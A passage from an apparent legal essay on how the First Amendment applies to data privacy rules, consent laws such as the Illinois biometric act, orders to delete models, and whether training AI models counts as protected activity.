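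The narrow reading better describes what the Court decided, because a court does not decide a question it says it need not consider. So the beef jerky comparison did not save New Hampshire's kind of law, but the Court never held that the comparison was wrong. The broad reading is still hard to dismiss where someone passes information on. Kennedy supported his general statement with cases about a taped phone call, the alcohol content on a beer label and a credit report sent to five subscribers. In each case someone communicated facts to people who would read or hear them, and the credit report case shows that the audience can be small and paying. None of the cases involved storing data, or analyzing it without sharing the result, so they give the broad reading much less support for those activities.

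Breyer noticed that, on the narrow reading, the majority pointed Vermont toward a law that would block more information from more people, even though the commercial speech test favors limited restrictions. A state could then cure its First Amendment problem by restricting researchers and journalists along with the detailers. A law's exceptions, however, are evidence of its purpose. If Vermont had wanted to keep doctors' habits private, it would not have opened the records to everyone but marketers. The Court had reasoned similarly about the media-only ban in *Florida Star*. Still, a broad law has to justify everything it blocks, and the Court said only that such a case would be different, not that the state would win.

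The choice between the readings matters beyond medicine. Companies have used the broad reading to challenge even laws that require them to share data, as DoorDash did in its suit over New York City's rules on restaurant customers' information.

### The government's motive

Some regulation of information obviously has nothing to do with free speech, and under either reading a judge still needs a way to tell which. Jane Bambauer, a law professor, offered one in *Is Data Speech?* (2014). She pointed out that a streak of paint on a crash barrier can show when a car hit it, how fast the car was going and what color it was. A city that repaints the barrier destroys that information without censoring anyone. But suppose Congress ordered scientists to destroy climate measurements and stop drilling the ice and sediment cores that the measurements come from. Any court would see a First Amendment problem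 there, although instruments recorded the data and no author expressed an opinion.

She argued that the difference is the government's motive. The city wants a clean barrier, whereas Congress in her example would want to keep people from knowing something. Under her test, if the state regulates information because it informs people, the First Amendment applies and the state must justify the regulation. She based the test on a right to create knowledge, which covers observing and recording as well as speaking. Without that right, the law would favor old technology, since a reporter who takes careful notes of an event is protected but one who films it on a phone may not be.

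She accepted that her test has sweeping results. Under it, nearly all privacy law regulates information because it informs people, so even HIPAA would need a justification. She thought such laws could survive, because preventing a serious and probable harm can outweigh the right to learn, but the government would have to prove the harm.

Neil Richards had already defended the opposite view. He was answering Volokh's article on information privacy. Richards (2005), in *Reconciling Data Privacy and the First Amendment*, replied that few data privacy rules regulate speech at all. He took the rules by type:

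- Collection rules limit how people gather information about others, and courts have upheld them in many settings.
- Use rules govern decisions. A lender who turns down an applicant because of her medical history is acting on information, not speaking.
- Disclosure rules are harder, but in the database setting they mostly regulate how two parties to a commercial transaction treat what one learned from the other. The law has always protected confidences of that kind.
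- Telemarketing rules do restrict commercial speech, and the First Amendment allows a good deal of that.

Richards accepted that free speech generally wins when people sue the press for publishing embarrassing truths, but he objected to treating consumer protection as censorship. He warned that doing so would let judges take over national policy on information and, like Breyer six years later, compared it to *Lochner*. In 2015 he applied the argument to *Sorrell*. He wrote that Vermont's law discriminated by viewpoint, so it would have failed even if it had covered only unprotected speech, and that its real fault was regulating too little.

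Bambauer objected that scholars such as Richards had worked backward from the privacy laws they liked and had no coherent account of what the First Amendment covers. She had a point about Richards's commercial label, since newspapers also sell information, and Kennedy noted in *Sorrell* that much valuable speech has an economic motive. She also disputed the price-fixing example, which Selya used too. She argued that antitrust law punishes the agreement between competitors, and their words are only evidence of it. A ban on selling a list of facts, by contrast, targets only the facts.

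Richards is more convincing on rules about how data is used. A law that forbids employers to use genetic tests in hiring is meant to stop them from acting on knowledge, so Bambauer's test would probably require a court to review it under the First Amendment, though few people would call hiring decisions speech. The disagreement is smaller in practice, because both writers would strike down Vermont's law and both could uphold HIPAA. They differ on who has to prove the case. Under Bambauer's approach, a state needs evidence of harm before it restricts a database, while under Richards's, a company that objects has to persuade the legislature.

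### Gathering facts and publishing them

Richards thought that data collection rules raise almost no First Amendment problems, but Bambauer thought they often do. Two federal appeals courts have also disagreed.

Wyoming passed laws in 2015 against collecting "resource data", meaning information about land and its use, including water, soil and wildlife, on open land without the owner's permission. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Western Watersheds Project et al v. Attorney General et al* (2018), the laws at first covered only data that someone submitted or meant to submit to a government agency. Agencies had to erase anything collected in violation and could not consider it in their decisions. A first offender faced up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine, more than for ordinary trespass. Conservation groups and press photographers sued, and legislators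 rewrote the laws in 2016. The new version no longer mentioned agencies, but it punished anyone who crossed private land without permission to reach neighboring land, even public land, and collected data there. Taking a photograph and noting its location counted as collecting data.

The trial judge dismissed the challenge because he thought the revised laws did not affect protected speech. The Tenth Circuit disagreed in *Western Watersheds Project v. Michael* (2017). Courthouse News' *Tenth Circuit Won't Give Wyoming's Ag-Gag Law Free Pass* reports that Judge Carlos Lucero quoted Kennedy's statement about the creation of information and concluded that collecting the data was "the protected creation of speech". The court accepted that nobody has a First Amendment right to trespass. But, as the law news site JD Supra explained, the state had to justify adding a heavier penalty for trespassers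 who gathered facts. The case went back to the trial judge, who ruled for the challengers in 2018. He noted that boundaries in Wyoming are often unmarked and GPS devices imprecise, so a careful person could break the law by mistake.

In *Dahlstrom v. Sun-Times Media* (2015), the Seventh Circuit in Chicago reached the opposite result. David Koschman had died in 2004 after a confrontation with a group that included a nephew of Chicago's mayor. Police put the nephew in a lineup with five officers as fillers, and witnesses did not identify him. The *Chicago Sun-Times* later suggested that the lineup was unfair because the officers looked too much like him. It printed their photographs and names, which the police department had released, and added their birth months and years, heights, weights, and hair and eye colors. The officers alleged that the newspaper had taken these added details from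 state motor vehicle records. They sued under the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that forbids obtaining or disclosing personal information from such records except for listed purposes.

The Seventh Circuit treated the ban on obtaining the records as a limit on access, not on speech, and asked only whether it was rational. Publishing the details was speech, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny to the ban on disclosing them. It considered the disclosure ban content-neutral because the ban depended on where the information came from, so the newspaper could have printed the same heights and weights if it had learned them lawfully. The law survived because the paper had allegedly broken it to get the details, unlike the radio host in *Bartnicki*, and because the details added little to photographs readers could already see.

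The newspaper arguably had the better case for protection, since its story was about whether the police had favored a mayor's relative. A court that took Kennedy's words about creating information literally would have had trouble treating the paper's research as mere access. But the two rulings are consistent given where the facts were. The Wyoming photographers recorded what anyone standing on public land could see, and the state raised the penalty because they recorded it. The *Sun-Times* took facts from a government file that Congress had closed to most people, and nobody has a general right to see a closed file. Bambauer's test distinguishes the cases less clearly, because it would call for scrutiny in both. The Wyoming laws plainly aimed to restrict knowledge, and the early rule that agencies must ignore the data is good evidence of that. But Congress also closed driver records because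 of what people might learn from them.

### The pharmacy records

Suppose a state forbids developers to train sales assistants for drug companies on doctors' prescription records, like those in the developer's third collection, but lets the state university train a model on them that recommends generic drugs. The state would have repeated Vermont's mistake, and the law would probably be struck down on either reading. Arguing that training a model is not speech, which is a separate and disputed question, would not help the state much, because training data would be like the ink in Kennedy's example and the state would be denying it to one side.

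A general confidentiality law is the hard case. Suppose a state forbids pharmacies to sell or disclose any record that identifies a doctor, except to fill prescriptions, settle insurance claims and run audits. On the narrow reading, the law does not single out a point of view and resembles the kind of statute that Kennedy thought would present a different case. A court following Richards would treat it as a regulation of pharmacies' business and almost certainly uphold it. On the broad reading, selling the records is speech, so the state must show that the law survives at least intermediate scrutiny.

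That would be harder to prove for doctors' records than for patients' records. A patient's illness is among the most private facts, but a doctor's prescriptions are professional work done under a license, and *Sorrell* only assumed that doctors have an interest in keeping them confidential. The general law would also harm the public more than Vermont's did, because it would close the records to journalists looking for doctors who overprescribe opioids. If the state added an exception for journalists, it would be choosing among speakers again, though it could argue that it chose them because their work helps patients and not because of their opinions. The credit bureau's defeat in *Trans Union* suggests that a careful state could win even on the broad reading. The state would need evidence that disclosure harms doctors or their patients, and Vermont's finding that "a few" doctors felt harassed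 would not be enough.

The result also depends on what the developer does with records it already holds. If it uses them to decide which doctors should receive its own advertisements, Richards would call that a business decision. *Sorrell* casts some doubt on this, because the Court struck down Vermont's law, including the third part, which barred drug companies from using records that way. If the developer publishes a ranking of the state's heaviest opioid prescribers, it is speaking on a matter of public concern, and the *Daily Mail* rule protects it as long as it got the records lawfully.

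A pharmacy chain can get by contract much of the protection that the state would struggle to impose by law. Data miners already lease their reports under nondisclosure agreements, and a chain could sell its records on the condition that the buyer not train a model on them. Volokh, who opposes most privacy laws on free speech grounds, accepts that people may protect privacy by contract. But such a condition binds only the buyer who agreed to it, and doctors have no say in whether the pharmacy asks for one.

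## May the law require consent before personal data are collected or used for training?

A consent law lets the person described in a record decide who may use it, which a contract between a pharmacy chain and a data miner does not. Judges have usually upheld such laws under intermediate scrutiny when a company got the information from its own customers, though a divided appeals court struck one down in 1999. The question is harder when a developer copies strangers' posts and photographs from the web, because the people whose consent it would need are not its customers. Two trial judges in Illinois have upheld a consent law even in that situation, but most states avoid the issue by exempting public information from their privacy acts.

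### How consent rules work

An opt-in rule bars a company from using someone's data until that person agrees, while an opt-out rule allows the use until the person objects. Most people never respond, so the default determines what happens to most of the data. If a phone company writes to 100 customers and five reply, an opt-in rule lets it use at most five customers' records, while an opt-out rule lets it use at least 95.

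Many laws also require a company that collected data for one purpose to ask again before using them for another. A photo storage service, for instance, would need new permission before training face recognition software on its users' pictures. Some of these laws give people a right to have their data deleted, which is hard to apply to a trained model.

Governments defend consent rules as milder than bans because people can still say yes. Companies reply that an opt-in rule works much like a ban when hardly anyone responds.

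### The telephone cases

In 1998 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted how phone companies could use customer records, which show whom people call, when, and what services they buy. A company could assume a customer's approval for marketing within the service the customer already had. For any other use, even to talk to its own customers, it needed explicit advance consent, as the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, later explained.

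The phone company U.S. West argued that the rule restricted its speech to its customers, and the Tenth Circuit agreed in *U.S. West v. FCC* (1999). The majority applied the commercial speech test and thought the government had to identify a particular harm, such as embarrassment, harassment or identity theft, rather than rely on privacy in general. Even if the government's interest was substantial, the majority found, the FCC had not shown why an opt-out rule would fail. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Court Overturns FCC Rule on Phone Customer Data*, the majority said the agency "merely speculate[d]" that many people care strongly about their privacy but would not bother to opt out.

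The FCC did have some evidence. When U.S. West phoned customers to ask for permission, 33 percent refused, 28 percent agreed, and the rest hung up or asked not to be called again. The majority answered that these people might just dislike sales calls. In dissent, Judge Mary Briscoe pointed out that Congress had required the customer's approval, and that an opt-out system counts silence as approval. The panel voted two to one, and the full court left the ruling in place by six to five (Gregson, 2000, *Supreme Court declines to review privacy rules*).

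The FCC switched to an opt-out rule in 2002, which also let carriers share records with joint venture partners and contractors, as Courthouse News recounts. Then it emerged that data brokers were getting call records by impersonating customers. In 2007 the agency again required opt-in consent before a carrier shared records with outside partners for marketing.

In *NCTA v. FCC* (2009), however, the D.C. Circuit upheld the consent rule. It reasoned that privacy includes deciding who receives information about you, so sharing it without consent is itself a harm. It also accepted that records are at greater risk once more companies hold them, and considered an opt-out rule only slightly less of a burden on speech than requiring consent. The same court had taken a similar approach in *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), the case about a credit bureau's marketing lists. It said there that Congress meant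 to prevent the spread of people's financial details, which the government could not do without restricting the speech.

The two telephone rulings differ partly because they involved different rules. U.S. West wanted to use its own records to talk to its own customers, who probably expect that, while the carriers in 2009 wanted to give the records to outsiders. But the judges also disagreed about what counts as harm. If losing control of information is enough, an opt-in rule will nearly always look well designed, since it gives control back. That makes the D.C. Circuit's reasoning very useful to regulators. It also explains why free speech advocates distrust it, since a person who objects to a newspaper's accurate story has lost control of information too.

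In *ACA Connects v. Frey* (2020), internet providers challenged a Maine law that required them to get opt-in consent before using or selling customers' personal information, such as browsing history and location, and barred them from charging more to customers who refused. The providers argued that the law singled them out while leaving Google and Facebook unrestricted. Judge Lance Walker applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to strike the law down on the pleadings. The providers dropped the case in 2022, before a trial could test Maine's evidence. Their complaint has some force, but a provider can see traffic to nearly every site a customer visits, and the Maine law, unlike Vermont's in *Sorrell*, did not favor one side of a debate.

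Lower courts have typically applied intermediate scrutiny to limits on the commercial processing of consumer data, often noting that the data were not a matter of public concern, according to EFF, a digital rights group that supports such limits.

### Promises, property and trust

In the subtitle of his 2000 article on information privacy, Volokh warned of "a right to stop people from speaking about you". He thought that if courts let the government silence true statements because their subject wants to control them, people would use the same reasoning to restrict other speech that upsets its subject. He would still enforce contracts, and would let a legislature add a promise of confidentiality to contracts that lack one, as long as the parties can agree otherwise. An opt-in rule for phone customers comes close to such a default, but a company that scrapes photographs has made no promise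 to the people in them.

Samuelson considered the ownership argument the same year in "Privacy as Intellectual Property?". She saw the appeal of a property right in personal data, which would make companies bargain for the data they use. But she doubted that it would fit, because copyright and patent are justified as incentives to create, and that reason doesn't apply to an address or an illness. Property is also easy to transfer. A patient who lets a hospital use her medical history does not want the hospital to resell it, and a right as transferable as a copyright would make resale easier. Samuelson suggested borrowing instead from trade secret licensing, which lets the recipient use information only for the agreed purpose. Her doubts weaken the ownership argument apart from any First Amendment objection, because ownership might not protect privacy.

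Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, offered a third basis for regulation in "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment" (2016). A fiduciary is someone who must act for another person's benefit, such as a doctor or lawyer. A state may punish a doctor who sells a patient's secrets, but usually could not punish a newspaper that lawfully obtained and printed them. Balkin attributed this difference to the doctor's relationship with the patient, and argued that many online companies have a similar relationship with their users, who depend on them, are invited to trust them and cannot see what they do. He would give these companies lighter duties than doctors have, mainly a duty not to win users' trust and then use their data against them.

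Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors of an advertising company already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when the company exploits its users' data. This is a good reason to doubt that a fiduciary duty to users would change much, but it does not make such a duty unconstitutional. In AI training, the duty could cover what people type into a chatbot, but not posts by people who have never used the developer's products.

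### Faceprints made from public photographs

Clearview AI built its business on photographs of strangers that it copied from public websites, including social media. It had indexed more than three billion by 2021, according to JURIST's *Illinois court denies Clearview AI's motion to dismiss privacy lawsuit* (2021). Its software turns each face into a faceprint, a set of numbers describing the face's geometry. A customer who uploads a picture of an unknown person gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where they appeared.

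The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) forbids private companies to collect a person's faceprint without written notice and written consent. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the act in state court, and individuals brought class actions that came before a federal judge in Chicago. Clearview argued in both courts that the First Amendment required dismissal, and both judges refused to dismiss the suits.

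In August 2021 Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson accepted that making faceprints "involves expression and its predicates", according to EFF, which had filed a brief against Clearview. She applied intermediate scrutiny because she considered the law content-neutral. The law exempts some organizations, but Law Street Media quotes her as saying that its exceptions "do not appear to favor any particular viewpoint". She found that protecting people from biometric surveillance was an important interest, because someone whose biometrics are compromised has little recourse. She also found that the consent requirement went no further than necessary, because it gave control back to the person. When Clearview said the law would damage its business, she replied that the company had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints".

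In February 2022 Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman reached the same result under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning a draft card, which applies intermediate scrutiny to conduct that mixes speech with something else. According to internetcases' *Biometric privacy statute does not violate First Amendment*, she found that the law neither restricts a viewpoint nor targets public discussion of an entire topic. She thought it was narrow because residents could still share their biometrics by consenting.

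Volokh and Bambauer (2020), in *Brief of Amici First Amendment Clinic at Duke Law*, supported Clearview, arguing that the First Amendment protects collecting and analyzing public information. The Federalist Society's *ACLU v. Clearview AI* presents the related criticism that the law depends on content, because a company has to look at what the data describe to know whether the law applies. Vera Eidelman, an ACLU lawyer, answered that Clearview may still gather photographs, republish them and say who it thinks is in them, because the law stops it only from capturing faceprints without consent.

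Eidelman's answer distinguishes this law from a ban on publishing a fact, but it does not fully meet the objection. A faceprint is new information made from public information, and Kennedy wrote in *Sorrell* that creating information is speech. Clearview also can't realistically get consent, because it usually doesn't know who is in a photograph until it has analyzed the face. The law is therefore nearly a ban for scrapers, although an employer can ask workers for consent before scanning their fingerprints. Even so, the rulings seem right under intermediate scrutiny, because people can't change their faces as they can a stolen password, and a faceprint lets a stranger identify someone walking past.

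Neither ruling went through an appeal on the First Amendment question. In 2022 Clearview settled with the ACLU and agreed not to give private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois law. In 2025 California's Court of Appeal rejected a related defense, as Dinzeo (2025) reported in *Clearview AI can't use free-speech law to escape California biometric privacy suit*. But that court was applying a state statute that lets courts dismiss baseless suits over speech early, and according to Bloomberg Law, its opinion was unpublished.

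The Clearview class actions show how much plaintiffs depend on having a statute. The parties agreed to give the class a 23 percent stake in Clearview, which the trial court valued at about $51.75 million. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else in the country one. On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* because nobody had represented the people who got one share. The court added that differences between state laws might justify the unequal amounts. It called the nationwide unjust enrichment claim "speculative" because the plaintiffs accused Clearview only of scraping and analyzing photographs that were already public.

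A developer that trains an image generator on its fourth collection, the posts and photographs, may fall outside the Illinois law if it never measures a face, because the statute excludes photographs themselves. Whether the law applies also depends on where the conduct takes place. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded a set of a million Flickr photographs that IBM had annotated with face measurements, because the relevant conduct had not taken place primarily in Illinois.

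### TikTok and the interest in limiting collection

The U.S. Supreme Court considered limits on data collection in *TikTok v. Garland*, decided on January 17, 2025. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app, which had 170 million American users, or lose access to the American market. TikTok gathers data such as users' locations, phone contacts and private messages, and the government feared that China could demand this data. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and unanimously upheld the law.

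The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to keep data away from a foreign adversary, a reason the justices called "decidedly content agnostic". TikTok objected that other apps collect similar data. The Court replied that the government need not solve a whole problem at once and may single out a company that poses a special risk. TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as limits on sharing data with China, but intermediate scrutiny did not require Congress to choose the mildest.

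The TikTok ruling helps defenders of consent laws, since the Court treated a wish to limit data collection as unrelated to speech. Under Bambauer's test the restriction would be related to speech, because Congress restricted the data to keep China from learning from them. But the ruling depends heavily on national security, on judges' deference to Congress on that subject, and on TikTok's size. The Court remarked that data collection is common and that a law aimed at another speaker would need its own analysis. A state that wants to restrict an ordinary American developer could not use most of this reasoning.

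Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, noted that a user who lets TikTok read a contact list hands over names and photographs of "unconsenting third parties". AI developers face the same problem with almost any collection of posts, because people write about their friends and relatives.

### Why state privacy acts exempt public information

About twenty states have general privacy acts, which typically let residents see, correct and delete the data companies hold about them and opt out of sales. These acts usually do not cover "publicly available" information. California's definition includes government records and anything a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made public. California also exempts lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern, in wording that closely follows the *Daily Mail* cases.

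Legislators have a constitutional reason for the exemption, because a rule against repeating a fact from an open record would conflict with *Cox* and *Florida Star*. California's 2018 act at first exempted government records only if a business used them for a purpose compatible with the reason the government kept them. The legislature deleted that condition in 2019, after critics had questioned whether it was constitutional. Legislators also have a reason based on consent, because American privacy law treats a person who discloses something in public as having used up their control over it (Solow-Niederman 2026, *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*).

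The consent reason is weak for much of what appears online. If a woman shares a photograph with a friend without setting limits, and the friend posts it publicly, California's definition can treat it as public although she never chose to publish it. To prevent this, she would have had to set limits before she knew her friend would post it. The constitutional reason is stronger, but it mainly concerns publication. It does not settle whether a legislature may limit bulk copying, and the Clearview rulings suggest that legislatures sometimes may.

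For the developer, the exemption covers most of the home addresses, public posts and public photographs. It does not cover posts limited to a chosen audience or, in California, biometric data collected without the person's knowledge. California's attorney general also concluded in 2022 that an inference a company makes to profile someone can be personal information even if it is based on public sources. So a developer may store a man's public posts about his diet, but the act could apply if it labels his file "probably diabetic". A 2024 amendment adds that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it.

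### Buying data and asking for them

Solow-Niederman argues that developers take advantage of the overlap between privacy and copyright law. She writes that copyright aims to give creators an incentive, while privacy law aims to give people control. A company that calls its training data "public" can claim fair use under copyright and point out that privacy law offers little protection for what is already exposed. The same company may call its data proprietary when someone asks to see them. In one lawsuit, OpenAI resisted producing a training dataset on that ground. It also invoked its users' privacy when newspapers asked for records of ChatGPT's answers.

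These positions conflict less than they seem to. Every fact in a collection can be public while the choice of what to include stays secret, and trade secret law has long protected such secrets. Her argument is more persuasive about the people the data describe, whom developers seldom have to consult. In two early suits against OpenAI and Google, judges dismissed sprawling complaints that included privacy claims. The plaintiffs then abandoned one case and kept only a copyright claim in the other.

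Copyright suits cost developers far more, so they look for data that come with permission. One way, which Solow-Niederman calls "buy", is to license content from a company that holds it. Reddit has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, though the writers were not parties to the deals. The other way, "ask", is to get broad consent from the developer's own users through terms of service and privacy policies. OpenAI trains on what individual American users type into ChatGPT unless they opt out.

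Her analysis complicates the case for consent laws because they may favor large companies. A company with hundreds of millions of users can show them all a consent box, but a startup or a university has no such user base to ask. Benkler made a similar prediction about exclusive rights in information. To make consent meaningful, a legislature would have to regulate how companies ask for it as well as whether they ask.

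### Bills and laws aimed at AI data

In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a broad federal rule. The U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) would let people sue anyone who collects, uses, sells or otherwise exploits their data without "express, prior consent". Training an AI model on personal information would count as exploitation, according to Biometric Update's *Senators move to block unauthorized use of PII in AI models*. The bill would also bar training on copyrighted works without permission, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Senator Hawley's office. It went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and the wtfvote.us page *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* listed no further action as of June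 2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill would be easiest to defend where a company uses its own customers' data for a new purpose, because the telephone and internet cases support opt-in rules for that use. If courts read the bill to cover facts on public pages, a company that repeated such a fact could invoke *Florida Star*. If the bill's copyright part removed the fair use defense for training, developers could argue under *Eldred* that Congress had altered copyright's traditional limits and that the change therefore requires further First Amendment review.

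New Jersey went beyond requiring consent on June 30, 2026, when it banned the sale of sensitive personal data, including health conditions, religious beliefs, biometrics and precise location. Faegre Drinker's *New Jersey Enacts Sweeping Data Broker and Data Collector Registration Law* notes that the ban applies to every kind of seller and has no exception for consent. A data broker, or a company that collects data from consumers and sells them to brokers, faces a penalty of $50,000 per record. Maryland also bans such sales, and Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut ban some of them, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bans the Sale of Sensitive Data, Creates Data Broker Registry* (2026).

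New Jersey's ban has no exception for people who consent, which creates a constitutional risk. Judges have praised consent rules because willing people can still share their data, but under New Jersey's law a patient cannot choose to sell her records through a broker to a company developing a diagnostic model. A court applying the commercial speech test would ask why an opt-in rule with a clear, separate question would not be enough. Supporters can argue that a ban is the only reliable protection when people click "agree" without reading. They can also cite *Trans Union*, which upheld a ban on selling marketing lists.

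Courts may not have to decide this question soon. WilmerHale's *New Jersey Enacts Law Establishing Data Broker Registration Regime* (2026) quotes an official in Governor Mikie Sherrill's administration as saying that it would not enforce the law until the legislature fixed "certain defects". Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* adds that regulators would consider complaints that the ban is unclear when enforcing it. The ban also uses definitions from the state's privacy act, which exempts public information, so it would do little to restrict the use of public posts that a developer scraped itself.

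### Orders to delete a model

A developer that trains a model on data it had no right to use still benefits from the data after deleting them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has therefore required some companies to delete the models too. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned the feature on, although it was on by default for most users, and that the company used their pictures to develop face recognition technology. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with the pictures. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that, according to the government, its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The drugstore chain Rite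 Aid accepted a similar term in 2023 over its use of face recognition on shoppers.

All three companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the First Amendment limits such orders. The Everalbum order would be easy to defend, even on Volokh's view, because the company had misled its own users about what it would do. An order against a developer that had scraped public pages and made no promises would be harder to justify. If 10,000 faceprints collected in violation of the Illinois law were mixed with a billion lawful training records, deleting the model would also destroy what it had learned from the lawful records. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to explain why damages, or retraining without the faceprints, would not be enough.

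## Is training a model protected by the First Amendment?

Courts normally apply serious First Amendment review to an order to delete a model, or to a law against training one without consent, only if training counts as protected activity. No court has directly decided whether it does. The closest rulings concern chatbot output, computer files for printing guns, and copyright in the texts a developer copied.

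To train a model, a developer gathers copies of texts or images and chooses which ones to keep. For a language model, the developer's computers then take a passage from that collection, have the model predict the next word, and adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next word more likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The result is a file of weights, which the developer can keep private or publish. People who think the First Amendment protects training mostly focus on gathering and choosing the material, while their opponents mostly focus on the computing and the file.

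### Training as reading

Matt Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, argues that anyone who can lawfully access information may analyze and build on it. He wrote the piece for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. His position rests on the constitutional right to receive information, which protects readers as well as speakers.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office held back a copy of the *Peking Review* until the addressee returned a card saying he wanted it. The Supreme Court struck down the law requiring this because it burdened the reader's First Amendment rights. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing obscene films in his home. A state may ban the sale of such films, but the Court wrote that the Constitution "protects the right to receive information and ideas".

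*Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) gave listeners less protection. American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused to admit him. The Court accepted that the professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but because the government had given a legitimate reason for excluding him, the justices would not weigh that reason against the professors' interest. Corbin Barthold relies heavily on the right to receive information in *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the policy group TechFreedom, but he calls *Mandel* "a wash" and admits that parts of *Stanley* seem to be about privacy in the home.

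These cases would help a developer if a state barred it from texts that anyone else may read. They would help much less against an owner who does not want to share its texts, because the publisher of the *Peking Review* was willing to send the magazine.

They also involved people who wanted to read or watch something, whereas nobody at an AI company reads most of its training data. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) reports that Judge Alsup compared training to human reading in his ruling on Anthropic. David Atkinson, in *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can’t You?*, answers that if learning entitled AI companies to collect any work they liked, it would entitle everybody else to do the same. His objection doesn't defeat the comparison, but it limits how much the comparison helps developers. A person may learn from any book she has lawfully obtained but has no right to steal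 one. Alsup drew a similar line between training and pirated copies.

Training may also be protected even if no person reads the data. A law against recording an astronomer's telescope images would restrict what people can learn, even though nobody looks at the images until software has sorted them. The right to receive information belongs to the people who use the machine, and it protects them because they will eventually learn something. It therefore fits a research model better than one that only steers a robot arm.

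### Choosing the data

Barthold's second argument compares a developer to an editor. Florida and Texas had limited how social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because those courts had not considered everything the laws covered. A majority also said that a company engages in expression by "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others", which is what a social media feed does. Barthold says that a developer makes the same kind of choice when it selects training data, because a model tends to reproduce the range of views in that data. Michel Paradis's *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) gives the example of two models, one trained only on Fox News transcripts and the other only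 on MSNBC's, that would describe the world very differently.

Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument in court in April 2026, when it sued to block a Colorado law. The law required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination, for instance in lending and hiring. xAI cited *Moody* and called developing a model an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It said it might have to retrain its chatbot, Grok, or weight parts of the training data differently to comply, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)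 reported.

Colorado can answer that it was regulating loans and jobs. Even Barthold accepts that a state may forbid employers from using a language model to discriminate. xAI's claim is more persuasive for a chatbot that discusses fairness with the public than for a system that scores loan applications.

The comparison with *Moody* has other weaknesses. Barthold acknowledges in a footnote that the Court did not need its discussion of feeds to decide the case, though he rightly adds that the majority meant it to guide the lower courts. The Court also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, without applying the company's own content standards. More importantly, a newspaper shows its readers the articles it has chosen, while a chatbot's users never see the training data. The choice of data reaches them only through its effect on the answers.

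In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett also questioned whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Barthold replies by citing *Hurley* (1995), in which the Court treated a St. Patrick's Day parade in Boston as the organizers' expression even though they admitted nearly everyone. A developer that gathers most of the public web could say that it too combines many voices without editing each one. But parade organizers put their marchers in front of an audience, and a developer often chooses data for reasons unrelated to any message, such as removing duplicates or broken pages.

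Some training choices are plainly expressive. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution" that sets out the values it wants them to follow. Doğa Özden's *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (2026) compares this to *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs, even though the state had called the websites a commercial product. An essay published by Lawfare, a legal website, describes an AI constitution as both a statement of a company's values and a way to control the model. A law that rewrote those values would therefore be much more likely to face strict scrutiny than one that limited how many web pages a developer may store.

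### Inputs to later speech

The argument from knowledge is broader because it doesn't depend on editorial judgment. Training finds patterns in a collection that people can then use to write, translate or do research, so a limit on the data also limits that later speech. Bambauer's right to create knowledge would cover training. Supporters can also cite *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), in which four justices called the right to receive ideas "a necessary predicate" to a person's own speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to let Los Angeles punish booksellers for unknowingly stocking obscene books, because booksellers would then stock only books they had checked and the public would have less to read. A developer facing similar liability might drop lawful material from its collection.

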